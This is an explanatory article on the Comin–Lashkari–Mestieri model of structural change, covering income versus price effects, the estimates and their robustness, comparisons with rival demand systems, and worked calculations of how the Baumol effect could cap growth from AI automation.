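# The Comin–Lashkari–Mestieri model of structural change and the Baumol limit on AI-driven growth

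## How does the model tell the effect of higher incomes from the effect of changing prices?

Structural change is the long-run movement of spending, output and jobs between sectors of an economy, typically from farming to manufacturing and later to services. Economists explain it in two ways. People buy different things as they grow richer, and changes in relative prices shift how spending is divided even if nobody is better off. *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2021) builds a growth model that includes both causes and separates their effects. The derivations are also in the June 2020 manuscript of the same title (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2020). This distinction bears on how far AI could speed up growth, though the paper does not discuss AI.

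The model has to explain changes such as the decline of farm work in the United States. Agriculture employed 41 percent of the US workforce in 1900 and 1.9 percent in 2000 (Dimitri, Effland and Conklin 2005, *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy*). On-farm jobs made up 1.2 percent of US employment in 2022 (Kassel 2023, *Agriculture and its related industries provide 10.4 percent of U.S. employment*). Farms lost workers even though their productivity grew by 1.9 percent a year between 1948 and 1999, faster than the 1.3 percent in manufacturing.

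### Prices

The classic account of the price effect is Baumol's (1967) *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, which supposes an economy with two sectors that pay the same wage. Output per hour grows at a steady rate in one sector and stays constant in the other. A half-hour horn quintet, for example, takes five players a total of two and a half hours of labour, however productive factories become. If wages and factory productivity both rise by 2 percent a year, the labour cost of a factory good stays constant, while the labour cost of the concert rises by 2 percent a year without limit.

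If buyers keep spending the same fraction of their money on concerts, they hear fewer and fewer concerts relative to the goods they buy. If they instead keep the ratio of concerts to goods fixed, workers move from factories to concerts and total growth falls toward zero. In that case, with 2 percent productivity growth in the factories and half the workforce in each sector at the start, Baumol's formula gives growth of 1 percent a year at first, about 0.5 percent after fifty years and about 0.25 percent after a hundred. The Baumol effect is this fall in overall growth as slow-improving sectors become relatively more expensive and take a growing share of spending.

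The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines which of these outcomes occurs. It is the percentage change in the relative quantities people buy when relative prices change by one percent. Two brands of mineral water have a high σ, since a small price difference sends most buyers to the cheaper one. Haircuts and shirts have a low σ. Suppose haircuts double in price relative to shirts and σ is 0.5. People then buy about 29 percent fewer haircuts per shirt, but each haircut costs twice as much, so spending on haircuts relative to shirts rises by 41 percent. If σ is 1, the fall in quantity offsets the rise in price and relative spending stays the same. If σ is above 1, relative spending on the good that became more expensive falls. Goods with σ below 1 are called gross complements, and the Baumol effect occurs only with such goods.

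Ngai and Pissarides (2004) extended the argument to any number of sectors in *Structural Change in a Multi-Sector Model of Growth*, published in the American Economic Review in 2007. In their model, if one sector's productivity grows one percentage point a year more slowly than another's, its relative price rises by one point a year and its relative employment grows at (1 − σ) times that gap. They also corrected Baumol's account of growth by including capital in the model. Total output can then keep growing at a constant rate while labour moves toward the sector with the slowest productivity growth, at least if output is measured in units of manufactured goods.

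Aghion, Jones and Jones base a well-known argument about AI on this account. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, they model output as a combination of tasks with σ below 1, where capital performs some tasks and people perform the rest. Automating more tasks enlarges the automated part of the economy, but as capital accumulates, automated output becomes cheaper and its share of spending shrinks. In one of their examples, a constant fraction of the remaining tasks is automated each year. Automation approaches completion, yet growth stays steady and labour still earns about two thirds of income. They argue that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

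Their formal model has no income effect, because tasks combine the same way at every level of wealth. If rising incomes caused part of the historical shift into services, attributing the whole shift to prices gives a wrong estimate of σ, and therefore of the strength of the bottleneck.

Changing prices alone do not seem to explain the shift between sectors. Comin and colleagues report that between 1950 and 2000 farming fell from 8 to 2 percent of US value added and manufacturing from 41 to 28 percent, so farming shrank by roughly 60 percent relative to manufacturing. With the productivity gap of 0.6 points a year and σ = 0.5, the formula of Ngai and Pissarides gives a fall of only 14 percent over fifty years. Even at σ = 0, where people never substitute, it gives 26 percent. This is a rough calculation, not a result from either paper, and it ignores trade and investment goods, but the difference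 between the calculated and actual falls is large.

### Incomes

The other account starts from the fact that people who already have enough to eat spend little of any extra income on food. An Engel curve plots how much of a good people buy at each level of income, with prices held constant. Preferences are homothetic if doubling a household's income doubles its purchases of every good. Real preferences are nonhomothetic, because a household whose income doubles will not buy twice as much rice and may more than double its restaurant meals. Kongsamut, Rebelo and Xie's *Beyond Balanced Growth* (2001) presented a model that reconciles steady aggregate growth with the move of labour from agriculture into manufacturing and services. Ngai and Pissarides objected that the model works only under a restriction that ties the parameters of preferences to those of production.

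That model uses Stone–Geary preferences, long the standard way to put income effects into growth theory. The household first buys a fixed subsistence amount of certain goods, then divides the rest of its budget in constant proportions. If a household needs $100 of food and spends 10 percent of its remaining income on more food, food takes 55 percent of the budget at an income of $200, 19 percent at $1,000, 10.9 percent at $10,000 and about 10.5 percent at $20,000. The income effect fades as income grows because the subsistence amount becomes a trivial share of the budget.

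Using Stone–Geary preferences for a rich country means assuming that further income growth has almost no effect on how spending is divided. When Comin and colleagues fitted these preferences to their data, the subsistence terms for the United States never exceeded 0.1 percent of total spending, so almost any further shift had to come from prices. But in data for OECD countries from 1970 to 2005, after an adjustment for prices, spending on services relative to manufacturing keeps rising with income and shows no sign of levelling off.

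Stone–Geary preferences also make it harder to separate the two effects. They belong to a broad class in which utility is the sum of separate contributions from each good. Within that class, a good's income and price elasticities are mathematically linked, a result known as Pigou's law, so an estimate of one partly determines the other.

### The demand system

Comin and colleagues avoid both problems with nonhomothetic CES preferences (CES stands for constant elasticity of substitution), which economists had studied since the 1960s and 1970s but had not put into a growth model of this kind. The definition gives the living standard C only implicitly, as the number that solves

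Σᵢ Ωᵢ^(1/σ) · (qᵢ / C^εᵢ)^((σ−1)/σ) = 1.

Here qᵢ is the quantity of good i, C is the real consumption index, Ωᵢ is a fixed taste weight, and εᵢ is the good's income parameter, which the paper calls the nonhomotheticity parameter. The base sector, which is manufacturing in most of the paper, has ε = 1.

We can think of C^εᵢ as the amount of good i needed for a living standard of C. This amount barely rises with C for food, whose ε is close to zero, but grows faster than C for services, whose ε is above 1. Meeting the requirement costs the household pᵢ · C^εᵢ, and good i's share of spending, ωᵢ, is proportional to Ωᵢ(pᵢ · C^εᵢ)^(1−σ). A higher living standard therefore affects the budget in the same way as a price rise, most strongly for goods with a high ε. If every ε equals 1, the requirements all grow at the same rate and the preferences reduce to ordinary CES.

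Dividing the share of good i by that of good j and taking logarithms gives the equation on which the whole paper rests:

log(ωᵢ/ωⱼ) = (1−σ) log(pᵢ/pⱼ) + (1−σ)(εᵢ−εⱼ) log C + constant.

The left side is the log of spending on i relative to spending on j. The price effect is (1−σ) log(pᵢ/pⱼ). When σ is below 1, a rise in the relative price of i increases relative spending on it, which is the Baumol effect; the sign reverses when σ is above 1. The income effect is (1−σ)(εᵢ−εⱼ) log C. It depends on the two income parameters only through the gap between them, and it doesn't fade as C grows, because each doubling of C adds the same amount to the log ratio. The constant contains the taste weights. Relative employment is proportional to relative spending in the model, so the same equation also describes where people work.

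C itself does not appear in any statistics. To get at it, the authors solve the demand for the base good, here manufacturing (m), which gives

log C = log(E/pₘ) + log(ωₘ)/(1−σ),

where E is total spending. All three ingredients are observable. Suppose σ is 0.5, spending measured in manufactured goods doubles, and manufacturing's share of the budget slips from 30 to 27 percent. Then C rises by 62 percent rather than 100. The falling share is a sign that other things have become dearer, or weigh more in the budget at the higher living standard, so that the doubling overstates the gain. Since σ appears in this formula too, the authors estimate it together with the income parameters. Differences in budgets among households that face the same prices pin down the income effect, and differences in relative prices pin down σ.

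### Putting numbers in

The authors calibrate their growth model with σ = 0.5 and a gap of 0.2 between the income parameters of services and manufacturing. With these values, if services double in price relative to manufactured goods, the log spending ratio rises by 0.5 × ln 2, or about 0.35, and relative spending on services rises by 41 percent. If C doubles and prices stay the same, the log ratio rises by 0.5 × 0.2 × ln 2, or about 0.07, and relative spending rises by 7 percent. For a household that starts with two thirds of its budget in services, the price change raises that share to 74 percent and the income change raises it to 68 percent.

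So a doubling of relative prices has five times the effect of a doubling of incomes here. Either effect could still have mattered more in history, because incomes have often doubled several times while relative prices moved much less.

The two effects can also come from a single cause. A better tractor makes food cheaper relative to other things and makes everyone a little richer. The equation counts the first change under prices and the second under C. It therefore separates two channels of demand without showing whether the underlying cause was a change in supply or in demand.

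One way to tell the two effects apart is to look at quantities. In the example, when services become more expensive, they take up more of the budget even though people buy 29 percent fewer of them per manufactured good. When C rises at constant prices, both spending on services and the quantity of services rise. Researchers disagree about which pattern the data show. Ngai and Pissarides cite cross-country evidence that the real share of services in consumption falls very gradually as income rises, which is consistent with a pure price explanation with a small σ. Comin and colleagues find that real and nominal sector ratios move in the same direction across their panel. If that is right, prices alone cannot explain the pattern, because a small σ can make the fall in relative quantity arbitrarily small but cannot turn it into a rise.

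Adding the income effect explains more of the decline in US farming. According to the paper, C grew by a factor of approximately 2.94 in the United States between 1950 and 2000. (Conventionally deflated consumption grew by a factor of 3.20; C grows more slowly as spending moves toward sectors with a high ε.) The calibration sets ε at 0.05 for agriculture. With σ = 0.5, the income effect alone cuts farming relative to manufacturing by about 40 percent, compared with 14 percent for the price effect, and together they cut it by almost half. The actual fall was roughly 60 percent, so part of the decline remains unexplained. These estimated declines, too, are calculated from the paper's formula and are not among its results.

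### Luxuries that become necessities, and the hump in manufacturing

The income elasticity of a good is the percentage by which purchases rise when total spending rises by one percent at constant prices. In this demand system it equals

σ + (1−σ) εᵢ/ε̄,

where ε̄ is the average of the income parameters, weighted by each sector's share of spending. With σ below 1, a good is a luxury (elasticity above 1) if its ε lies above that average and a necessity if it lies below. The parameter ε stays fixed, but the average moves. As people grow richer, spending shifts toward high-ε sectors and ε̄ rises, until a good that used to be above the average finds itself below.

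In the paper's household surveys, manufactured goods take 27 percent of spending in both the Indian and the US sample, but food and agriculture take 52 percent in India and 12 percent in the United States. With the calibrated parameters (0.05 for agriculture, 1 for manufacturing, 1.2 for services), ε̄ is 0.55 in India and 1.01 in the United States. The income elasticity of manufactured goods is then 1.41 in India and just under 1 in the United States, although the goods, the parameters and the budget share are the same. Comin and colleagues estimate that this elasticity was 1.15 in Tanzania in 2000, where manufactured goods were a luxury, and 0.95 in the Netherlands, where they were a necessity.

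The same mechanism makes manufacturing rise and then fall. At constant prices, its share of spending grows as long as

(εₘ−εₐ) ωₐ > (εₛ−εₘ) ωₛ,

with a for agriculture and s for services. The left side measures how fast manufacturing gains on farming, the right side how fast it loses to services. In a poor economy ωₐ is large and manufacturing expands. Growth shrinks ωₐ and enlarges ωₛ, so the inequality flips at most once and never flips back. With the calibrated parameters the turn comes when agriculture's share of spending has fallen to about a fifth of that of services.

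The table shows an imaginary economy that starts with 70 percent of its spending on agriculture. Relative prices never change, so all the changes in spending shares come from the income effect.

| Real spending (start = 1) | Agriculture | Manufacturing | Services |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 15% | 15% |
| 3.3 | 41% | 26% | 33% |
| 43 | 12% | 33% | 55% |
| 2,900 | 2% | 28% | 70% |

Manufacturing's share rises quickly because its income parameter is far from agriculture's. The share then falls very slowly because the parameters for services and manufacturing differ by only 0.2. A steady rise in the relative price of services would speed up the fall considerably.

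## What did the estimates find, and how firm are they?

The demand equation needs a value for σ and an income parameter for every sector. Comin and colleagues estimate these values from the budgets of US households and again from the postwar histories of 39 countries, and they use an Indian survey to check the income parameters. They consistently find that σ is below 1 and that demand rises fastest with income for services and slowest for farm products, but the sizes of the effects differ a great deal between the data sets.

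### Households

The US data come from the Consumer Expenditure Survey for 1999–2010, which recorded each household's spending for up to four consecutive quarters. The sample has 60,925 observations, all from urban households with a head aged 25 to 64. Agriculture here means food eaten at home. Manufacturing covers goods such as vehicles and clothing, and services include housing, health care and restaurant meals.

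A household that buys a car has unusually high spending that quarter, much of it on manufactured goods, but it is no richer than before. To avoid mistaking such purchases for an income effect, Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri use income as an instrument for spending. They predict each household's quarterly spending from its annual after-tax income and income quintile, and use only the predicted part. Because local demand can push up local prices, they similarly predict each region's prices from prices in the other regions.

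The baseline estimate of σ is 0.26. With ε set at 1 for manufacturing, it is 0.80 lower for agriculture and 0.65 higher for services. For the average household, a 1 percent rise in total spending raises purchases of food by 0.37 percent, of manufactured goods by 0.83 percent and of services by 1.20 percent. Adding controls for region and time gives estimates of σ from 0.20 to 0.33, and of the gap in ε between services and manufacturing from 0.65 to 0.85.

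The model assumes that income parameters stay the same as people get richer. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri test this by splitting the sample at the median income. The services gap is 0.75 in the poorer half and 0.59 in the richer half, with standard errors of 0.19 and 0.16. The two estimates are statistically indistinguishable, but the standard errors are too large to rule out a moderate decline.

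The Indian National Sample Survey, with 293,007 observations from 2007 to 2012, has no reliable price data. Comin and colleagues therefore assume that households in the same district, month and income quintile face the same prices, and they compare households within each such group. This removes prices from the equation, so the survey cannot yield an estimate of σ. The method also identifies the income parameters only up to a common multiple, so it gives the ratio of the services gap to the agriculture gap but not the size of either. That ratio is 0.78 in India. The same method gives 0.80 for the United States, and the baseline US estimates give 0.81. The ratios are close even though household budgets in the two countries are very different, but the ratio for the poorer half of Indian households is 1.11 and very imprecise.

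### Countries

The country data cover 39 economies, from Ghana and India to Taiwan and the United States, for an average of 42 years each. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri use employment instead of spending on the left side of the equation, because official figures for sector output already include the prices meant to explain them. Each country has its own constant for each sector, so the estimates depend on how each country changed over time.

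The last two columns of the table show how much spending on services rises relative to spending on manufactured goods. These figures are not in the paper but follow from the demand equation.

| Data | σ | ε, agriculture | ε, services | If services double in relative price | If C doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US households | 0.26 | 0.20 | 1.65 | +67% | +40% |
| 39 countries | 0.57 | 0.02 | 1.17 | +35% | +5% |
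| OECD countries only | 0.25 | 0.01 | 1.27 | +68% | +15% |
| Non-OECD countries only | 0.63 | 0.09 | 1.18 | +29% | +5% |
| 39 countries, services as base sector | 0.33 | 0.14 | 1.23 | +59% | +11% |

The confidence intervals are wide. For all 39 countries, the 95 percent interval runs from 0.32 to 0.69 for σ and from 0.07 to 0.60 for the services gap. For the non-OECD countries alone, the interval for σ runs from 0.06 to 0.74. These intervals come from only 50 resampled data sets, so each endpoint depends on one or two draws.

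In the last row of the table, σ falls from 0.57 to 0.33 when services or agriculture replaces manufacturing as the base sector. In theory the choice of base makes no difference, because the same preferences produce the same behaviour whichever sector has its ε set at 1. The data evidently do not fit the model exactly, and the estimated size of the Baumol effect depends on which sector is the base.

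The income effect on services is also much weaker in the country data than in the household data. The services gap is 0.65 among US households and 0.17 across countries, and its ratio to the agriculture gap falls from about 0.8 to about 0.2. Differences in definition do not seem to explain this. A restaurant meal, for example, counts as a service in the household data, although part of its value comes from farms and factories. Reassigning such value to the sector that produced it still leaves a services gap of 0.64 among households. Weighting households by their spending, as national totals implicitly do, also changes little. The growth model is calibrated to the country estimates.

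Those estimates depend on the strong assumption that changes in a country's tastes are unrelated to changes in its income and relative prices. Income rose in most countries over these decades, and the regression has no separate constant for each year. If the whole world shifted toward services for some unrelated reason, the estimated income effect would include that shift. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri reply that OECD and non-OECD countries give similar income parameters, and that the same bias is unlikely to arise in two such different groups. This is a reasonable answer for influences specific to one group, but a weaker one for influences common to both.

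Some causes may belong under neither heading. In *Aggregate Employment and the Rise of Services across Time and Countries*, Duarte and Restuccia document large changes in the share of working-age people who have jobs. These changes are closely linked to the growth of service employment but not systematically related to income or productivity growth.

### Where "over 73 percent" comes from

Comin and colleagues use their estimates to measure how much of past structural change came from incomes and how much from prices. For each country and year, the model predicts the log of the ratio of farm jobs to manufacturing jobs, and does the same for service jobs. Each prediction is the sum of a price term, an income term and a constant for the country. They drop the constant and divide the variance of each remaining term by the variance of their sum.

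For agriculture relative to manufacturing, the price term alone accounts for 2 percent and the income term for 98 percent. For services relative to manufacturing, the figures are 27 and 84 percent, which add up to 111. They can exceed 100 because

Var(price + income) = Var(price) + Var(income) + 2 Cov(price, income),

and here the covariance part is about −11 percent. The two terms tended to move in opposite directions and partly cancelled out, so their sum varied less than the separate variances would suggest.

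The "over 73 percent" figure is the lower of the two income shares, and comes from subtracting the 27 percent price effect from the total of 100 percent. This subtraction assigns the overlap between the two effects to incomes, not to prices as stated in the manuscript. Because the overlap is negative, the income share falls from 84 percent to 73.

The "over 75 percent" share for income effects that later writers quote comes from the abstract of the July 2019 draft by Comin and colleagues, who calculated it by a different method. The April 2020 revision and the June 2020 manuscript both give "over 73%". The abstract published in Econometrica attributes "the bulk" of the change within countries to income effects but gives no percentage. In Dartmouth's *New Study Finds That Income, Not Prices, Drives the Economy* (2021), Comin puts the share at over 90 percent, without a derivation. The best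 figure to cite is 73 percent, because it is in the latest manuscript and comes with a calculation that readers can check.

All of these percentages are shares of what the model predicts, which can be much less than what happened. In the 2019 draft, after each country's average is removed, the model explains 58 percent of the remaining variation for agriculture relative to manufacturing, but only 14 percent for services relative to manufacturing. The authors attribute the low figure partly to outliers. Prices alone explain 14 percent of the variation for agriculture and 2 percent for services. Incomes therefore contribute at least 76 percent of the explained part for agriculture (1 − 14/58) and 86 percent for services (1 − 2/14), hence "over 75 percent". But incomes and prices together leave most of the within-country variation in service jobs relative to manufacturing jobs unexplained.

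The 2020 calculation also seems to leave in differences in average income between countries, even though it drops each country's constant. In 2000, consumption per person was 18 times as high at the 90th percentile of the sample as at the 10th. Such differences inflate the variance of the income term even if nothing changes over time. The reported variances also suggest that these differences were left in. For agriculture relative to manufacturing, the price and income terms together have 46 percent of the variance of the prediction, but the 2019 draft shows that only 7 percent of the actual variance occurs within countries.

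The 2019 method avoids this problem and still gives incomes the larger role, which makes the ranking more credible than the exact percentage. However, the method relies on a re-estimated σ of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.14. That estimate is not clearly different from 1, the value at which the price effect vanishes.

### Why the percentage can change

A variance decomposition depends both on how strongly people respond to prices and incomes and on how much prices and incomes changed in the data. In the country estimates for services, a given percentage change in relative prices has about six times the effect of the same percentage change in C. Incomes still dominate the decomposition, so the standard deviation of log C must have been about ten times that of the log relative price of services.

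The 73 percent figure describes the postwar decades in these 39 countries and cannot be carried over to a period in which relative prices move much faster. If relative prices had swung twice as widely, with the same preferences and income growth, the variance of the price term would have quadrupled from 27 to 108 on the paper's scale. That would have exceeded the income term, at 84, and made prices the larger influence.

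The share attributed to price effects varies with the countries included and the base sector used. For OECD countries, price effects account for 13 percent in agriculture and 36 percent in services. For the full sample, the price share in services ranges from 8 to 27 percent depending on the base sector. Manufacturing, the paper's main choice of base, gives the highest figure.

### Boppart's result and the rival demand systems

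In a 2014 Econometrica article, Timo Boppart found that income and price effects contributed about equally to the growth of services in the postwar United States. He used price-independent generalised-linear (PIGL) preferences. Like nonhomothetic CES, they have an income effect that persists as people get richer, but their elasticity of substitution varies over time instead of staying constant.

Comin and colleagues give two reasons for the disagreement. One is that Boppart compares services with everything else, while they separate agriculture from manufacturing. This cannot be the main reason, because prices still account for just 26 percent when they use only US data and merge the two sectors.

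Their other reason is the variable elasticity. Spending on services has grown faster than their relative price, so a model with a constant σ has to attribute the difference to income. If σ instead falls over time, the same price increase shifts spending more and more, and prices appear to explain more. To measure this, they generated artificial data from nonhomothetic CES preferences and analysed them with both demand systems. The PIGL version attributed four times as much of the variation to prices.

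The reply is only partly convincing. Its simulation assumes that people have nonhomothetic CES preferences, which is the point in dispute, and shows that PIGL would then overstate the role of prices. Simulating data from PIGL preferences instead would show whether nonhomothetic CES understates that role. The manuscript is also inconsistent about the mechanism. In the reply, Boppart's price elasticity declines with growth, but in an appendix, the elasticity of substitution in the same preferences increases with income.

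A comparison of fit offers more direct evidence. Comin and colleagues fitted three demand systems, each with three parameters common to all countries, and measured how well they predict changes in employment shares around each country's average. Nonhomothetic CES fits best but explains only 29 percent of this variation, compared with 14 percent for Stone–Geary and 13 percent for PIGL. PIGL follows the trend in services better than Stone–Geary. Its overall fit is poor mainly because the version tested gives agriculture and manufacturing the same income elasticity, so the result is evidence against PIGL as a three-sector model more than against Boppart's treatment of services.

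The evidence for some income effect is much stronger than the evidence for any particular percentage attributed to it. When σ is below 1, prices alone cannot make relative spending and relative quantities move together. In the data, their correlation is 0.96 for agriculture relative to manufacturing and 0.87 for services relative to manufacturing. The estimated model gives 0.94 and 0.71, although it was not fitted to these correlations.

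### Longer histories and finer sectors

Most of this evidence begins after 1945, but *A Theory of Structural Change That Can Fit the Data* (Alder, Boppart and Müller, 2022) follows consumer spending in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia over roughly a century. The share of services in US consumption rose only from 34 to 39 percent between 1900 and 1950, then climbed to 67 percent by 2014. The price of services relative to manufactured goods was fairly stable until about 1950, then rose steadily. On timing alone, this looks like a price effect, and Alder and colleagues accept that prices could explain the late rise of services if σ were low enough.

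But prices cannot explain the shift from food to services. Since 1950, both the price of food and the quantity people buy have fallen relative to services.

The same history is hard to reconcile with nonhomothetic CES. Before 1950, the relative price and quantity of food mostly moved in opposite directions. Alder and colleagues infer that the gap between the income elasticities of food and services was substantially larger after the war than before. But in nonhomothetic CES, the gap between two goods is (1−σ)(εᵢ−εⱼ)/ε̄, which shrinks as people get richer and ε̄ rises. They propose a more flexible class of preferences in which income effects can strengthen or weaken with income. They also take the differences between household and national data as a sign that relative prices played a significant part.

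Other recent work gives prices a smaller role. In *Heterothetic Cobb Douglas*, Bohr, Robert-Nicoud and Mestieri study preferences that keep the income effects but set every good's own-price elasticity to one, which rules out the Baumol effect by assumption.

The results also change when the sectors are narrower. Comin and colleagues repeat the country estimates with nine sectors, leaving out government services because they are missing from a third of the observations. The income parameter is 1.18 for community, social and personal services, 1.62 for trade, hotels and restaurants, and 2.17 for finance, insurance and real estate. In OECD countries the first figure drops to 0.85, below that for manufacturing. A single parameter for "services" averages over sectors that respond to income very differently. Sen (2024), in *Structural Change at a Disaggregated Level*, also argues that such differences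 matter.

With nine sectors, the estimate of σ falls to 0.10. At that value, doubling a sector's relative price raises relative spending on it by 87 percent, compared with 35 percent at the three-sector estimate. The drop is surprising because narrower categories are usually closer substitutes for one another. The model also imposes the same σ on every pair of sectors, whether the pair is farming and finance or two kinds of service.

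Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi relax this restriction in *Structural Change within the Service Sector and the Future of Baumol's Disease* (2017) by nesting one nonhomothetic CES system inside another, so that σ between goods and services can differ from σ among services. If σ among services is above 1, a service whose price keeps rising loses spending to other services, even while services as a whole take a growing share of the budget.

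## How much would this demand system slow growth if AI sped up only part of the economy?

Suppose AI raises productivity quickly in one part of the economy, the fast sector, and barely at all in the rest, the stagnant sector. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri did not study this case, but their equations cover it. The figures below are calculated from those equations, except where the text names a source. By default, they use the paper's calibration: σ = 0.5, with ε = 1 for the fast sector (as for manufacturing) and ε = 1.2 for the stagnant sector (as for services).

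### A ceiling on living standards

The simplest case is an extreme one. Hold people's income and the price of the stagnant good fixed, and let the price of the fast good fall all the way to zero. In the model, the spending E needed for a living standard C satisfies

E^(1−σ) = Σᵢ Ωᵢ (pᵢ · C^εᵢ)^(1−σ).

If we set E, C and both prices to 1 at the start, each Ωᵢ is simply that sector's initial share of spending. When the fast good becomes free, its term disappears. With both income parameters equal to 1, what remains is 1 = ω · C^(1−σ), where ω is the stagnant sector's initial share, so living standards can rise at most by a factor of

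ω^(−1/(1−σ)).

Living standards cannot exceed 4 times their initial level if the stagnant sector starts with half of all spending, or 25 times if it starts with a fifth.

Part of this gain comes from consuming more of the stagnant good. A household that spent half its budget on it can now spend the whole budget on it and buy twice as much. The rest comes from having unlimited amounts of the fast good, which can partly substitute for the stagnant one. If σ were zero, the fast good could not substitute for it at all, and the ceiling would be 1/ω, or 2 in this example.

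The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. The table shows the ceiling for some of the estimates from the previous section, still with equal income parameters.

| σ | Stagnant share 50% | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (nine sectors) | 2.2 | 6.0 | 13 |
| 0.26 (US households) | 2.6 | 8.8 | 22 |
| 0.50 (calibration) | 4.0 | 25 | 100 |
| 0.57 (39 countries) | 5.0 | 42 | 212 |

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, apply the same formula to tasks in production instead of goods in a household budget. They calculate that output rises 100-fold if AI does 90 percent of tasks at negligible cost and σ is 0.5. They call growth explosive when world output exceeds its previous peak by 30 percent in a single year, roughly ten times the recent rate. A 100-fold gain would sustain that pace for almost 18 years, a 25-fold gain for 12 and a fourfold gain for 5. So the ceiling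 doesn't rule out explosive growth, but limits how long it can last.

Erdil and Besiroglu take their range for σ, 0.45 to 0.87, from estimates of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. With a tenth of tasks left to people, output could rise at most 66-fold at the low end of that range and about 50 million-fold at the high end. They add that preventing massive increases in output would require σ below about a third, which they consider probably outside the plausible range. The estimates for US households (0.26) and OECD countries (0.25) are below a third. These measure substitution between kinds of consumption, not between tasks, so they don't refute the argument. But a bottleneck in what people buy could limit output considerably more than one inferred from capital and labour.

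Existing AI growth models may leave out this second bottleneck. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and its economic effects, uses a single constant parameter for how human and AI labour complement each other. Its documentation lists as a possible addition complementarities between commodities that are easier to automate and those that are harder.

The ceiling also assumes that the fast good becomes free, and the economy approaches that limit slowly. If the stagnant share starts at 20 percent, a 100-fold rise in fast-sector productivity makes people about 13 times better off, about half of the possible 25-fold gain. Erdil and Besiroglu qualify their own figure in a similar way, noting that if AI only ever adds nine times the existing input to each task, output can rise at most tenfold, even with full automation.

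### The income correction

So far both goods have had the same income parameter. If the stagnant good has ε = 1.2, people want relatively more of it as they get richer, which tightens the bottleneck. C then rises by a factor of 3.2 when the stagnant share starts at one half, and 14.6 when it starts at a fifth. These factors are not directly comparable with the earlier 4 and 25, because C is an index tied to the base good. It is better to compare costs at the initial prices, where the new living standard would have cost 3.6 and 16.5 times as much as the old one.

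The income correction therefore lowers the ceiling by about a tenth in one case and a third in the other. Even after the correction, reducing the stagnant share from a half to a fifth raises the ceiling more than fourfold. For a forecast, knowing how much of the economy AI does not speed up is more important than knowing the exact income parameter of services.

The ceiling depends heavily on whether the stagnant good is a luxury or a necessity. If the good has ε = 0.05, the value the paper uses for agriculture, and the stagnant share is one half, the ceiling is hundreds of billions of times the initial living standard, which is too high to matter in practice. People need hardly more of such a good as they get richer, so it barely limits growth in the rest of the economy. However, we cannot use data to test whether ε would stay at 0.05 through gains that large.

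### Growth along the way

We can't infer timing from a ceiling, so suppose that labour is the only input and the two sectors each start with half of spending. Productivity grows by 30 percent a year in the fast sector and 1 percent in the stagnant one. Workers move freely, and each sector's share of workers equals its share of spending. The total growth factor is the geometric average of the two sectors' growth factors, weighted by their current shares. With equal shares, it is √(1.30 × 1.01) = 1.146, or growth of 14.6 percent a year.

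| Year | Fast sector's share of spending | Growth of the economy | Real consumption (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 14.6% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 34% | 9.9% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 21% | 6.4% | 2.6 |
| 20 | 7% | 2.7% | 4.0 |
| 30 | 2% | 1.5% | 4.8 |

Even at the start, the economy grows at only half the explosive rate of 30 percent a year. For the whole economy to grow that fast, productivity in the fast sector would have to rise by about 67 percent a year. After two decades, growth has fallen back to an ordinary rate, although productivity in the fast sector is 190 times its initial level and still rising by 30 percent a year.

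A smaller stagnant sector mainly delays the slowdown. If its share starts at 20 percent, growth begins at 24 percent, falls to 14 percent after ten years and reaches 6 percent after twenty. The slowdown comes sooner with the household estimates (σ = 0.26, and ε = 1.65 for services). With equal initial shares, growth is already below 4 percent after ten years. If the stagnant good is a necessity with ε = 0.05, growth hardly slows and is still 14 percent after twenty years, because people spend more on the good as its price rises but less as their incomes rise, and the two effects nearly cancel out.

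Why is this slowdown so much more dramatic than anything in the historical record? With equal income parameters, the growth rate falls each year by approximately

(1−σ) × (fast share) × (stagnant share) × (productivity gap)².

A larger gap shifts spending faster and also increases the growth lost for each bit of spending that shifts. With a gap of 1 percentage point and equal shares, ten years of the Baumol effect lower growth by about a hundredth of a percentage point. In the scenario above, the gap is 29 percentage points and growth initially falls by about 1 percentage point a year.

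This may help reconcile the table with much more moderate forecasts. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) projects AI's effects on 65 US industries and finds that it could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. In these projections, the Baumol effect stays small if σ in final demand is large enough, or if labour and capital can move freely between industries. Labour also moves freely in the scenario above, but the gap between the sectors is far larger than such modest gains would suggest. A small Baumol effect in a forecast of moderate AI progress is not evidence that the effect would stay small if progress were very rapid.

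### Why prices take over from incomes

In this scenario, prices cause most of the movement between sectors, whereas incomes accounted for most of the predicted movement in the postwar data. Over the first ten years, the log ratio of stagnant-sector to fast-sector spending rises by 1.35. The price effect contributes 1.26 and the income effect 0.09. Prices cause 94 percent of this shift, and more than 90 percent over any period starting at year 0.

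Preferences are the same in the AI scenario as before, but prices and incomes change at very different speeds. In the paper's calibration, productivity grows by 1.3 percent a year in manufacturing and 1.1 percent in services, so the relative price of services rises by about 0.2 percent a year. C grew by roughly 2.2 percent a year in the United States between 1950 and 2000. Multiplying that growth by the 0.2 gap in the income parameters gives about 0.44 percent a year, so the income effect is about twice as large as the price effect. In the AI scenario, relative prices change more than a hundred times as fast as in the calibration, while C grows only about four times as fast as in the postwar United States.

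C changes more slowly than prices because of the Baumol effect. As goods from the sectors AI speeds up get cheaper, their share of spending shrinks, and they add less and less to living standards. The result doesn't depend much on the choice of estimates. Even with the household estimates, which have a much stronger income effect, prices account for 88 percent of the shift over ten years. σ therefore matters more than ε in an AI boom.

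### What GDP statistics would show

The table's real consumption column follows the usual practice in national statistics, which is to weight each sector's growth by its current share of spending and chain the yearly rates. After twenty years this measure is 4.0. For the same living standard, C is 3.3 if the fast good is the base and 4.3 if the stagnant good is. Over a short period, chained growth is approximately the growth of C multiplied by the average income parameter ε̄, so C grows more slowly than measured consumption whenever ε̄ is above 1.

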